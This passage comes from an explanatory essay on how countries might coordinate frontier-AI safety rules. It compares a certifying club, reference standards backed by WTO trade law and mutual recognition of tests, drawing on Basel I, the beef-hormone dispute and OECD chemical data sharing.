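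Shared procedures exist too, but mostly in domestic law, and internationally they are still promises. The EU and California already require large developers to have a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027 and 2028. South Korea requires something similar. China instead requires developers to file before launch, and its binding rules do not require them to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

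Countries have not agreed on a threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release or continue training. The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ figures only determine when duties apply. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit's declaration contained none. Stanciuc noted that the Paris Declaration of 2026 also lacked them. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want independent tests against agreed thresholds before release, and in September OpenAI called for common rules on when development should slow or stop.

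Until governments agree on a common threshold, developers set their own. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, and the EU's code lets developers decide what level of risk they will accept, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. Two companies with equally dangerous models could faithfully apply their own published frameworks and comply with SB 53, even if one released its model and the other withheld it.

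## The case for a club that sets the rules and makes outsiders want to join

The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration did not include the United States or China. Supporters of a club think it matters far more which countries agree than how many. A few countries have most of the customers for advanced AI, most of the companies that build it and nearly all of the specialised chips. If those few agreed on safety rules and kept the benefits for countries that follow them, other governments would have a selfish reason to adopt the rules too. The founding countries would not have to persuade 190 governments in advance, and fewer countries could weaken the first draft.

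The case for a club starts from free riding. If one country pays to make AI safer, other countries get some of the benefit free, so each government would rather let the others pay. A club adds a benefit that it can withhold from countries that don't pay. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a high carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. His simulations suggested that even small tariffs could keep a large group of countries in the club.

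### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a detailed version of such a club for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would write minimum standards with national regulators, then inspect each country to certify that it had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods with any AI from an uncertified country in their supply chain, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to that country.

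Certifying countries instead of companies means that each company deals only with its own country's regulator. This avoids foreign inspections, which governments with leading AI companies do not want. Inspectors can steal secrets, as many people believe happened in nuclear inspections. A country too small to run a regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies directly.

The standards could require each country to license AI developers, large data centres and the training of any model above a compute threshold. The proposal's example threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as training methods improved.

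Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US aviation regulator can ban all of a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets therefore has to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in which agreements with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.

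Trager and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. The most powerful countries all want safe skies, and those with nuclear weapons all want to stop other countries from getting them. These powers have no equally clear common interest in AI, and some might use an inspection body to learn what their rivals can do.

The boldest part of the plan would require countries to restrict trade with uncertified countries in order to be certified themselves. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave the job to another. If every member's law already restricted this trade, punishment would happen by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. But if one important market left, it could set off a chain of other departures. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary, partly because it would give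 other countries a reason to reach agreement in wider talks.

### Altman's forum

In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more detail in the *Financial Times*. He wanted "a US-led international forum" that would set safety standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

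Altman (2026), in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, an Arabic translation of the article, proposed that countries join the forum by committing to its rules. Their companies would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return would get dependable access to advanced systems. Altman thought the G7 countries could start the forum. He warned that if the world failed to set common standards, the only option left would be severe limits on AI, perhaps with each country acting alone.

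Trager and colleagues would mainly threaten outsiders with the loss of customers, whereas Altman would mainly offer them technology. A foreign parliament would accept an offer more readily than a threat. But OpenAI would supply some of that technology, so the forum would also recruit customers for the company, and members would depend on a few American companies for the benefit that keeps them in the group. Altman also wrote that elected representatives, not AI laboratories, should make the rules.

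Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for aviation or nuclear energy, two of the precedents Altman cites. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre. Analysts at the Brookings Institution wanted the G7 to accept the companies' help only if governments could enforce the result.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, again called for the United States to lead but proposed something looser. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. They would cover how much AI research AI itself is doing, when a human must review that research, and how to classify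 and report incidents. The world's government AI institutes would do the work through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because any government could decline to adopt them, these standards would be much closer to reference standards than to a club's entry condition.

The timing may explain some of the change. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* that American and Chinese officials had just discussed how to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Two days after the paper came out, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proposing a group of rich democracies that withheld technology from everyone else would have been awkward that week.

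### When an outsider joins

Whether a club grows depends on whether staying out costs an outsider more than joining. Suppose a country earns 1 unit a year from AI trade for every percentage point of the world market open to it. The club's members hold a share *s* of that market, in percentage points, and shut outsiders out. Following the club's rules costs the country *c* units a year. If it cares only about money, it joins when

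s > c.

Suppose the founders hold 40% of the market, and four outsiders, with different costs, decide one after another.

| Country | Share of world market | Yearly cost of the rules | Club's share when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 35 | 40% | Joins |
| B | 10% | 45 | 50% | Joins |
| C | 15% | 55 | 60% | Joins |
| D | 25% | 90 | 75% | Stays out |

B would have refused to join the original club, because joining would have cost it 45 and protected only 40 of trade. B joins because A did, and C joins because B did. If the founders had held 34% of the market, A would have stayed out and so would everyone else. The tipping point is 35%, which is what joining costs A, the most willing outsider. A club that starts just above that share ends up with most of the world market.

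The founders also influence the cost of joining, because they write the rules. If they made the rules a fifth more expensive, joining would cost A 42 for trade worth 40, and nobody would join. A club can therefore be too strict to spread unless its founders control a larger share of the market.

The process can also run backwards. Suppose a founder with 25% of the market leaves after the club has reached 75%. C now trades with members holding only 35%, too little to justify its cost of 55, so C leaves. B then has 25 of trade against a cost of 45 and leaves, and A follows. This is the cascade that worried Trager and colleagues. Banking may provide a real example. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie asks whether the level playing field in banking could survive if the United States, which has left other international agreements under President Trump, pulled back from the next Basel standards.

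Joining is less attractive to A if compulsory trade restrictions make it give up all its AI trade with outsiders. With the founders at 40% of the market, A would gain 40 of trade, lose 50 and pay 35 for the rules, so it would refuse. The founders would need more than 62.5% of the market to attract it. Compulsory restrictions therefore strengthen a large club but can stop a small one from growing, which is a good reason for the lead time that Trager and colleagues suggest before the restrictions take effect.

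### How Basel I began

The best precedent for a club is the origin of Basel I. In the early 1980s, several Latin American governments could not repay American banks, and the US government asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to those governments. Congress agreed but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that this would put them further behind Japanese competitors, so Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement, according to an article from the Cato Institute.

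American regulators then went to the British instead of waiting for the whole Basel Committee to agree. On 8 January 1987 the two countries published a joint scheme with five risk weights, from 0% for cash to 100% for ordinary company loans. In the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the regulators said their main objective was convergence among "countries with major banking centres" and that they hoped others would follow.

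The threat to Japan was mostly implicit. A foreign bank needed American permission to buy an American bank and British permission to take deposits in London, and regulators could ask about its capital before they agreed. Japanese banks were expanding quickly in both places. By 1988 the ten largest banks in the world were all Japanese, and they could not easily give up their business in New York and London.

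The negotiations moved in earnest to the Basel Committee only after Japan joined the talks in 1987. The Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988, giving banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

The club recruited Japan, its most important outsider, partly by accepting a weaker kind of capital. Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares in other companies, which they had bought cheaply long before. The Anglo-American scheme concentrated on "primary capital", which excluded increases in the value of such long-term investments. Basel I let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares towards a second tier of capital, which could make up to half of the total. A bank whose shares had risen in value from 10 to 50 could therefore count 18 of the 40 it had gained. When Japanese share prices collapsed in the 1990s, much of this capital disappeared just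 as the banks' loans were going bad.

Scholars disagree about why Japan and the others agreed. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein explained the accord as a solution to a shared problem. In his account, every government wanted safer banks but feared being undercut, and American and British leadership got them to move together. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the accord mainly moved costs from one country's banks to another's. They held that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about bank rescues but didn't want to put American banks at a disadvantage, so they used access to the American market to make Japanese banks bear some of the burden. Beth Simmons, in 2001, emphasized the size of the American and British financial markets. She argued that the dominant centres choose the rules that suit them, and other countries then decide whether copying them is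 worthwhile.

The order of events fits Oatley and Nabors, and Simmons, better than it fits Kapstein. The United States and Britain agreed on their own version and then presented it to the rest. Regulators who wanted only to solve a shared problem could have started in the Committee, where Japan already had a seat. Kapstein's account better explains why the European members, who were not the main target, went along. The concession to Japan suggests that market power got Japan to negotiate but did not let the Americans dictate the result.

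The disagreement affects how other countries would respond to an AI club. If Basel I was a way of raising rivals' costs, foreign governments have good reason to check whether an American-led safety standard would cost American developers the least.

### A list of offenders

Simmons contrasted bank capital standards with rules against money laundering. A bank that meets the leading centres' capital standard earns the trust of lenders and customers, so its government has a reason to copy the standard without being pressured. A small country can make money by accepting deposits without checking where they came from, so countries with large markets have to pressure it to adopt the rules.

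The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. In June 2000 it named 15 places as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, Panama and the Cayman Islands, and it added eight more the following year. By late 2006 it had removed all 23, after they changed their laws. Russia came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Today the Task Force keeps a "black" list and a "grey" list, and it assesses whether a country's rules work in practice as well as whether they exist.

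The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine a country, but banks elsewhere check payments from a country on its lists more closely or refuse them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Supporters of an AI club find this attractive because publishing a list costs little and private companies enforce it.

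But the pressure falls mostly on countries that need the members more than the members need them. In 2016 the Task Force's assessors found that the United States failed its standard for identifying who really owns companies, but the Task Force did not put it on a list. An AI version would probably be good at stopping small countries from becoming havens for reckless developers, but poor at disciplining the countries where those developers are now.

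### Letting the outsiders in

Successful clubs tend to come under pressure to share control. The Basel Committee had members from only 13 countries until 2009, although its rules had spread far beyond them. China, for example, modelled its 2004 capital regulations on Basel I, an accord it had no say in. Then the 2008 financial crisis, which began in the members' own banking systems, made it hard to defend a committee without China, India or Brazil. The G20 called for wider membership, and during 2009 the Committee expanded to 27 jurisdictions.

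ICH made a similar change in 2015, when it became an association under Swiss law and opened full membership to more regulators. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016 and China in 2017. China was overhauling its drug regulator at the time. Its patients often waited years longer than Americans for new medicines, and its companies wanted to sell abroad. No one had to threaten China to get it to join, because ICH offered a way to use the same trial data in several markets and a seat among the regulators who write the guidelines.

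Both cases support the idea that outsiders will adopt a club's rules for their own reasons and join later. But the founders could wait decades for China, which joined the Basel Committee 21 years after Basel I and ICH 27 years after its founding. On that schedule, an AI club that began with the G7 would admit China in the late 2040s or 2050s.

### Chips and models as the lever

A club for AI could withhold customers, chips and access to models. Chips look like the strongest of the three because few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. To withhold chips, Altman's forum would most need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, which supplies important chipmaking equipment and materials. Only the United States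 and Japan are G7 countries. Taiwan is outside the group, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU.

Controlling chips gives a club more power over developers than over users. As Trager and colleagues explain, running a model takes far less computing than creating one, so many people could run a frontier model if they obtained a copy. A chip ban can slow an outsider that wants to train the next frontier model, but it does little to stop one from using an open model it has downloaded or a closed one it has stolen.

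Governments can also cut off access to models, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign access, SiliconANGLE reported. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The shutdown gave other countries little reason to join a club, because people lost access in the United States, in countries with strict AI laws and in countries with none. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that good rules at home would not have kept the service running.

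The same doubt affects chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because of its rivalry with China rather than China's safety rules. Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for a country to receive chips, because exporters also have other motives. If China would not get the chips even after adopting every rule, the threat of withholding them gives it no reason to comply. By contrast, Japan's banks in 1987 already had access to New York and London, and they could keep it by accepting the capital rules.

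Exclusion may also encourage outsiders to build what the club withholds. In the example above, C joins because staying out would cost it 60 and following the rules only 55. If it can replace a tenth of the lost trade with sales at home or to other outsiders, its loss falls to 54, and it stays out. Outsiders responded this way after the United States tightened export controls on commercial satellites in 1999. A European manufacturer began selling a satellite that contained no American parts covered by the controls, and customers could launch it on Chinese rockets.

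The evidence on AI is mixed. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition. But they pushed Chinese AI companies that preferred Nvidia's chips towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which gave those suppliers customers and experience. Chinese developers also learned to work with the chips they could get, and in 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American rules. Even so, leading chips are much harder to copy than satellites, and a delay of several years would be valuable to a club that used the time to negotiate.

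Countries that want chips and models but have no frontier developers of their own are the outsiders most likely to join. Rules on training would burden them little, so even a modest club could attract them. Their companies would not build the most dangerous models, but their membership would still be useful because a developer that disliked the club's rules would have fewer places to move to.

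## The case for common reference standards backed by trade law

A club has to persuade or pressure each government to join, but supporters of common reference standards think countries could converge with much less diplomacy. An open technical body would write, for example, a standard method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Any government could then cite the standard in its own law, as many building codes cite standards for electrical wiring. A company that had met the standard in one country would have done most of the work of complying in others. Governments would not have to negotiate an AI treaty, because trade treaties already push them towards international standards.

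The best evidence for and against this idea comes from food standards. Until 1995, a government that did not accept a Codex standard was supposed to give the Codex secretariat its reasons, but the standard had little weight in trade law. That year a new trade agreement gave the standards much more weight, and the governments that write them began to behave differently.

### What trade law asks of a food regulator

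The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminants, pests and disease, and Codex is one of the bodies whose standards it recognizes. Suppose Codex allows up to 2 micrograms of a veterinary drug per kilogram of beef. Article 3 gives an importing country three options.

The country can copy the Codex limit, and WTO judges will presume that its rule is lawful. If it adopts only part of the standard, perhaps using the Codex limit for muscle but setting its own for liver, it loses that presumption, though an exporting country that complains must still make a case against the rule. It can also set a stricter limit or ban the drug, but either choice requires a scientific justification. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally, as long as it looks for better evidence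 and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

In practice, trade law puts pressure mainly on strict rules, because exporters have no reason to complain about lax ones. A country may have to defend a limit of 0.5 micrograms before the WTO, but probably never a limit of 10.

### The vote on beef hormones

American cattle farmers have used growth hormones since the 1950s because treated animals grow faster on less feed. European opinion turned against hormones in the 1970s, after farmers in France illegally gave a synthetic one to veal calves and consumers connected it with hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. In January 1989 the EU stopped imports of meat from animals treated with any of six hormones that the United States permits. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* notes that the ban also suited European beef farmers, who feared cheap imports.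 The United States responded with 100% tariffs on about $93 million a year of European goods.

JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex, reviewed the hormones in 1988 and 1989 and found five of them safe if farmers followed good practice. In 1991, Codex nevertheless declined to adopt limits for four of them. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* argued that this vote legitimised what Europeans called the "fourth criterion". Under that criterion, regulators ask whether anyone needs a new technology, as well as whether it is safe, effective and of good quality.

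When Codex returned to the question in Rome in July 1995, the WTO agreement had been in force for six months, so a Codex standard would have legal consequences. Spain, speaking for the EU, proposed waiting for a scientific conference that the EU was organising for later that year, but the motion failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, in which the delegates adopted the hormone standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session. The European observer protested that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promise of transparency and warned that the Europeans might rethink their participation. Several EU member states immediately dissociated themselves from that warning.

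At the same session, the EU won a postponement of limits for a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, by 33 votes to 31. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed delay on the beef hormones but supported it on this one. The votes were so close that a few delegations decided which hormones got an international standard. USDA (2012) reported that the limits for the milk hormone were still on hold 17 years later.

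### What "based on" means

The United States and Canada took the European ban to the WTO in 1996. The following year a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled against the EU. Under the agreement, countries are supposed to base their rules on international standards, and the panel decided that a rule is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection. That reading would have made Codex standards nearly binding.

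The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in 1998. The judges noted that the agreement uses "based on" in some places and "conform to" in others, and presumed that the negotiators meant different things by them. They described harmonization as "a goal, yet to be realized in the future", and would not assume that sovereign states had made voluntary recommendations binding without clearly saying so. The panel had treated a country's choice of a higher level of protection as an exception to a general duty, but the judges called it a right.

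The EU still lost, because a country that uses this right needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports its measure. The judges were fairly generous about what counts as one. The assessment need not show that the risk exceeds some minimum size, and another country or an international body can carry it out. A government may rely on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The assessment can cover risks from misuse, such as farmers giving cattle too much of a hormone, as well as risks from proper use.

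However, the assessment has to address the risk that the rule is meant to reduce. The EU's evidence on cancer concerned the hormones in general, and the studies of residues in meat from treated cattle had found them safe. One of the panel's scientific experts, Dr Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that eating treated meat would cause one of those cases. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU, but decided that one scientist's estimate, not based on a specific study of residues, could not outweigh the studies that had found the residues safe. The EU had also raised the danger of misuse of the hormones without assessing it properly.

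If a similar rule applied to AI, general evidence that AI models help hackers would probably not be enough to justify banning a particular model. The government would need tests of that model, or of very similar ones, in the kind of use it wanted to prevent. Few governments could run such tests themselves, but they could rely on another country's results.

### Paying to keep a ban

The WTO gave the EU 15 months to comply, until May 1999. The EU commissioned 17 studies and kept the ban. The United States asked for permission to impose duties on $202 million of European trade a year, and WTO arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. They allowed Canada C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In July 1999 the United States put duties of 100% on Roquefort, truffles, Dijon mustard and other foods, but spared British goods because Britain wanted to lift the ban. The American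 sanctions covered trade worth roughly 30 cents a year for each of the EU's 370 million or so people, so most Europeans would not have noticed them, though Roquefort makers would have.

In 2003 the EU changed the legal basis of the ban. It banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently, because its scientists had concluded that the hormone causes cancer. It banned the other five provisionally, under the clause for insufficient evidence. The United States called the new studies inadequate and kept its duties. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a panel's findings against the revised ban but could not complete its own analysis, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. The ruling therefore rejected neither the ban nor the sanctions, as ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* explained, so both could continue after twelve years of litigation.

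The United States and the EU settled by trading market access. In May 2009 the Office of the US Trade Representative announced that the EU would admit more American beef duty-free if the cattle had not received growth hormones, and that the United States would reduce its retaliation in return (USTR 2009). The EU later enlarged the quota to 45,000 tonnes, but other countries could use it too. By 2016, when American beef producers complained, suppliers such as Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled it. A further deal reserved 18,500 tonnes for the United States, rising to 35,000 over seven years, and Washington closed its tariff case, according to USTR's *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019). The quota still covered only hormone-free beef, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, so American ranchers gained a larger market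 by following the European rule.

This case offers defenders of reference standards some reassurance, because the EU kept the protection its voters wanted and the sanctions it faced were known and limited. But it is poor evidence that trade law makes countries converge, since the EU did not adopt the Codex standard even after a narrow vote, two rounds of litigation and a decade of sanctions.

### How legal weight changed Codex

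The WTO agreement probably did more to change the negotiations within Codex. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, compares the early Codex to a club of senior food safety officials who sought consensus. Burkard finds that after 1995 members worked with possible trade disputes in mind, and majority votes became more common. A 2012 vote on ractopamine, a feed additive, passed by 69 to 67.

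Delegates to the Codex Alimentarius Commission in Rome were already worried about the legal weight its standards would carry under the WTO. France reserved its position on a group of cereal standards because their optional provisions could become a reference for the WTO. The delegates as a whole complained that the meeting was too short for the longer debates that many issues now needed. At a later session, the United States objected to a set of guidelines that passed by 46 votes to 16. According to the Commission's record, it said that countries had not had the opportunity to consider the guidelines' legal effect under the WTO agreements.

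Trade law was not the only cause of division in Codex. Members had already split over hormones in 1991 because the issue was worth a lot of money to exporters. Much of Codex's work remained uncontroversial. At the 1995 session, France argued that the pH dividing ordinary whey powder from acid whey powder should be 5.8, not 5.1, and the standard went through anyway. But a delegation could no longer safely let a text it disliked pass and then ignore it at home, because an exporter might cite it in a case years later. Legal weight gives a country more reason both to follow a standard and to block one it dislikes.

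### AI standards and European law

The closest equivalent to Codex for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. About 45 countries participate actively, with one vote each. The committee has published standards on AI vocabulary and risk management and a technical document on treating unwanted bias. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023.

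ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard has no test that a model must pass, so a certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risks, but not how dangerous its models are. Anthropic uses the standard, but experts interviewed for Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) said that few companies adopt international AI standards.

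The EU gives companies a stronger reason to follow standards. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following a "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its official journal. A company can comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough. The EU has used this system since the 1980s for products such as toys and machinery. The WTO's presumption for Codex standards works in much the same way, but it protects governments from their trading partners rather than companies from their regulators.

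The two presumptions could reinforce each other. If ISO and IEC wrote a standard and the European bodies adopted it, a company in Brazil or Japan that already followed it would be ready for the European market. This has happened only in part. Roberts and Ziosi report that the European bodies will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly but found others inadequate for the AI Act. ISO generally treats risk as anything that could affect an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage risks to its objectives well and still turn down borrowers unfairly. The Europeans are therefore writing some standards of their own, which are late. For the largest models, the EU's code of practice fills the gap until harmonised standards exist.

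### Trade law beyond food

Product rules outside food safety mostly come under another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Unlike under the food safety rules, a government that departs from a standard does not need a risk assessment. Roberts and Ziosi say these exceptions are broad and lead to different national rules in practice.

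Article 2.4 can still force a change. The EU used to reserve the name "sardines" for a single species, found mainly in European waters. A Codex standard from 1978 let sellers use the name for other species if they added a description such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exports a Pacific species, complained to the WTO and won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule the following year. The governments that adopted the Codex standard could not have known it would bind them this way, because the treaty came 17 years later. An ISO standard for AI could likewise gain legal force that its drafters did not plan.

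The agreement less clearly covers the most advanced AI, because it applies only to goods. It applies easily enough to an AI system in a car or a medical scanner, and in 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement. But most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like buying a service. A separate WTO agreement governs services, and its duties on technical standards are much weaker. No WTO ruling has settled which agreement applies to a chatbot.

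National security creates an even larger gap, because it is the first legitimate objective that Article 2.2 lists. Most rules on frontier models deal with weapons and cyberattacks, so a government could easily argue that an international standard was ineffective for its security. Other WTO rules contain a broader exception for emergencies in international relations, and the United States maintains that no panel may second-guess a government that invokes it. The WTO's appeal court also stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that lost before a panel has often been able to stall the case by appealing.

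Trade law would therefore put less pressure on an AI rule than it put on the beef ban. This might make AI standards easier to negotiate, because delegations would have less to fear from a standard they disliked. But it also makes trade law a weak substitute for an AI treaty.

### Can anyone standardize the frontier?

Peter Cihon argued for international AI standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He wrote that existing standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and could do the same for AI. Other institutions, including the WTO, could then enforce these nominally voluntary standards. But he cautioned that the standards work then under way focused mostly on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and might do little for what he called "a culture of responsible deployment".

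Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi put the idea to 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, using fairness in language models as a test case. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. A 36-month process that began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would have ended in November 2025, when companies were already selling AI agents that the drafters had not seen when they started. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they allow less scrutiny and are still too slow.

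Another difficulty is that AI standards need far more supporting detail than standards for ordinary products. A factory can build a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and strength, but a standard that requires a company to evaluate its language model leaves open which questions to ask, how to score the answers and when to repeat the test.

Countries may also disagree about values. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said that deploying a system that followed a standard containing this rule would be illegal in Britain.

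Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies like ISO should standardize settled matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave cutting-edge testing to faster organizations. These include government AI institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which writes benchmarks. They do not want these groups to replace ISO, the way newer groups did when it failed to set the standards for the internet. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, but a chatbot works without a safety standard, so companies need outside pressure to adopt one. ISO already has links to governments and a certification system.

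The prospects for common standards may be better than the example of fairness suggests. Countries disagree deeply about what counts as fair, but none wants a chatbot to help a terrorist make nerve gas. Experts from rival countries could probably agree on how to measure a model's ability to do this sooner than on how to measure bias, though they might still disagree about how much of that ability to tolerate. The problem of speed applies just as much, and perhaps more, to catastrophic risks, because models' abilities in biology and hacking have improved so quickly.

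The best reply is that the government institutes could feed their work into international standards as they produce it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes have both technical staff and government authority, and it proposes different groups of countries for different standards. Allied countries could set safety thresholds together, because they have similar attitudes to risk. The United States and China could agree on how to respond to incidents. The ISO/IEC committee, which is slower but has wider membership, would handle standards that benefit from the broadest participation. For thresholds, though, this plan again comes close to a club.

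Unsettled questions can also become settled quickly. In 2023, publishing a framework for catastrophic risks was a new idea at a few AI companies. By the end of 2025, California had made it a legal duty for large developers, and the EU's code of practice had asked for something similar. ISO could turn such practices into standards a year or two after the institutes had tried them out. Even with that delay, the standards would help the many countries that have no institute.

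Lawmakers would still have to choose which document the law cites. If it cites only the settled standard, a company could earn a presumption of conformity for having a good process, while the test that shows whether its model is dangerous is in a specification with no legal force. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to follow the latest specification from an AI institute. But the institute's staff would then decide, in effect, which models companies could sell, and other governments would have as much reason to fight over the institute's choice of test as they had to fight over hormones in beef.

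## The case for recognizing each other's tests while rules stay different

Governments would have less reason to fight over a test if passing it did not settle whether a company could sell its model. Supporters of mutual recognition want governments to agree on how to test a model and report the results, and then to decide separately what is safe enough. Suppose a tester finds that a model helps novices through two of the five hardest steps in making a nerve agent. Britain could allow the model and France could refuse it without either repeating the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes something similar, a network of national institutions that would develop shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence".

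### Data, inspections and approvals

Data is the easiest thing for regulators to recognize, because a regulator that accepts a foreign laboratory's rat study still draws its own conclusions from it. Recognizing an inspection takes more trust, because the regulator relies on a foreign official to notice problems in a factory its own staff have not visited. A regulator that recognizes an approval gives up the decision itself, including the judgment about how much risk a benefit is worth.

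Few countries outside a close union such as the EU accept another country's approvals. Mexico does so to some extent for cell and gene therapies, where it relies on the decisions of regulators in reference countries (Verma and Arora, 2026, *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*). So few governments approve AI models that there are almost no approvals to recognize. China comes closest to approving them, but its test covers "socialist core values", and the US government is unlikely to accept a pass on it.

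### Safety data on chemicals

In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest safety-testing firms, had invented results for drugs and pesticides. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on how such laboratories must work, and the OECD countries soon adopted similar principles, called Good Laboratory Practice. In 1981 they also agreed to accept one another's safety data on chemicals.

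According to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, an OECD summary, a government must accept a foreign study if the laboratory followed both the OECD's Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines set out how to run each kind of study, while Good Laboratory Practice covers things like building layout, equipment calibration, animal handling and archiving results. Governments do not have to reach the same conclusions, so one country can ban a pesticide and another permit it based on the same study.

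Each government inspects its own laboratories, so the others need some assurance that it does this properly. *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes how evaluators visit each national inspection programme about every ten years to check. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms, and six, including India and Brazil, had fully joined by 2019.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates what companies gain. Testing a new pesticide costs about €21.5 million, and a company typically sells it in 3.5 of the world's major regions. Without the system, the OECD assumes, each further region would reject 35% of the data and make the company repeat those tests. The total bill would be

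21.5 + 2.5 × 35% × 21.5 = €40.3 million.

With the system it is €21.5 million. Across 11 new pesticides a year, the saving is about €207 million. For all chemicals, the OECD puts the net saving at €309 million a year, and the reduction in laboratory animals used at about 32,700 for new industrial chemicals alone.

Those figures come from a model, and the 35% comes from a survey of companies that could not observe what would happen without the system. But even if other regions would have rejected only 10% of the data, the saving on pesticides would still be about €59 million a year, seven times what the OECD's whole chemicals programme costs to run.

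### One trial, many regulators

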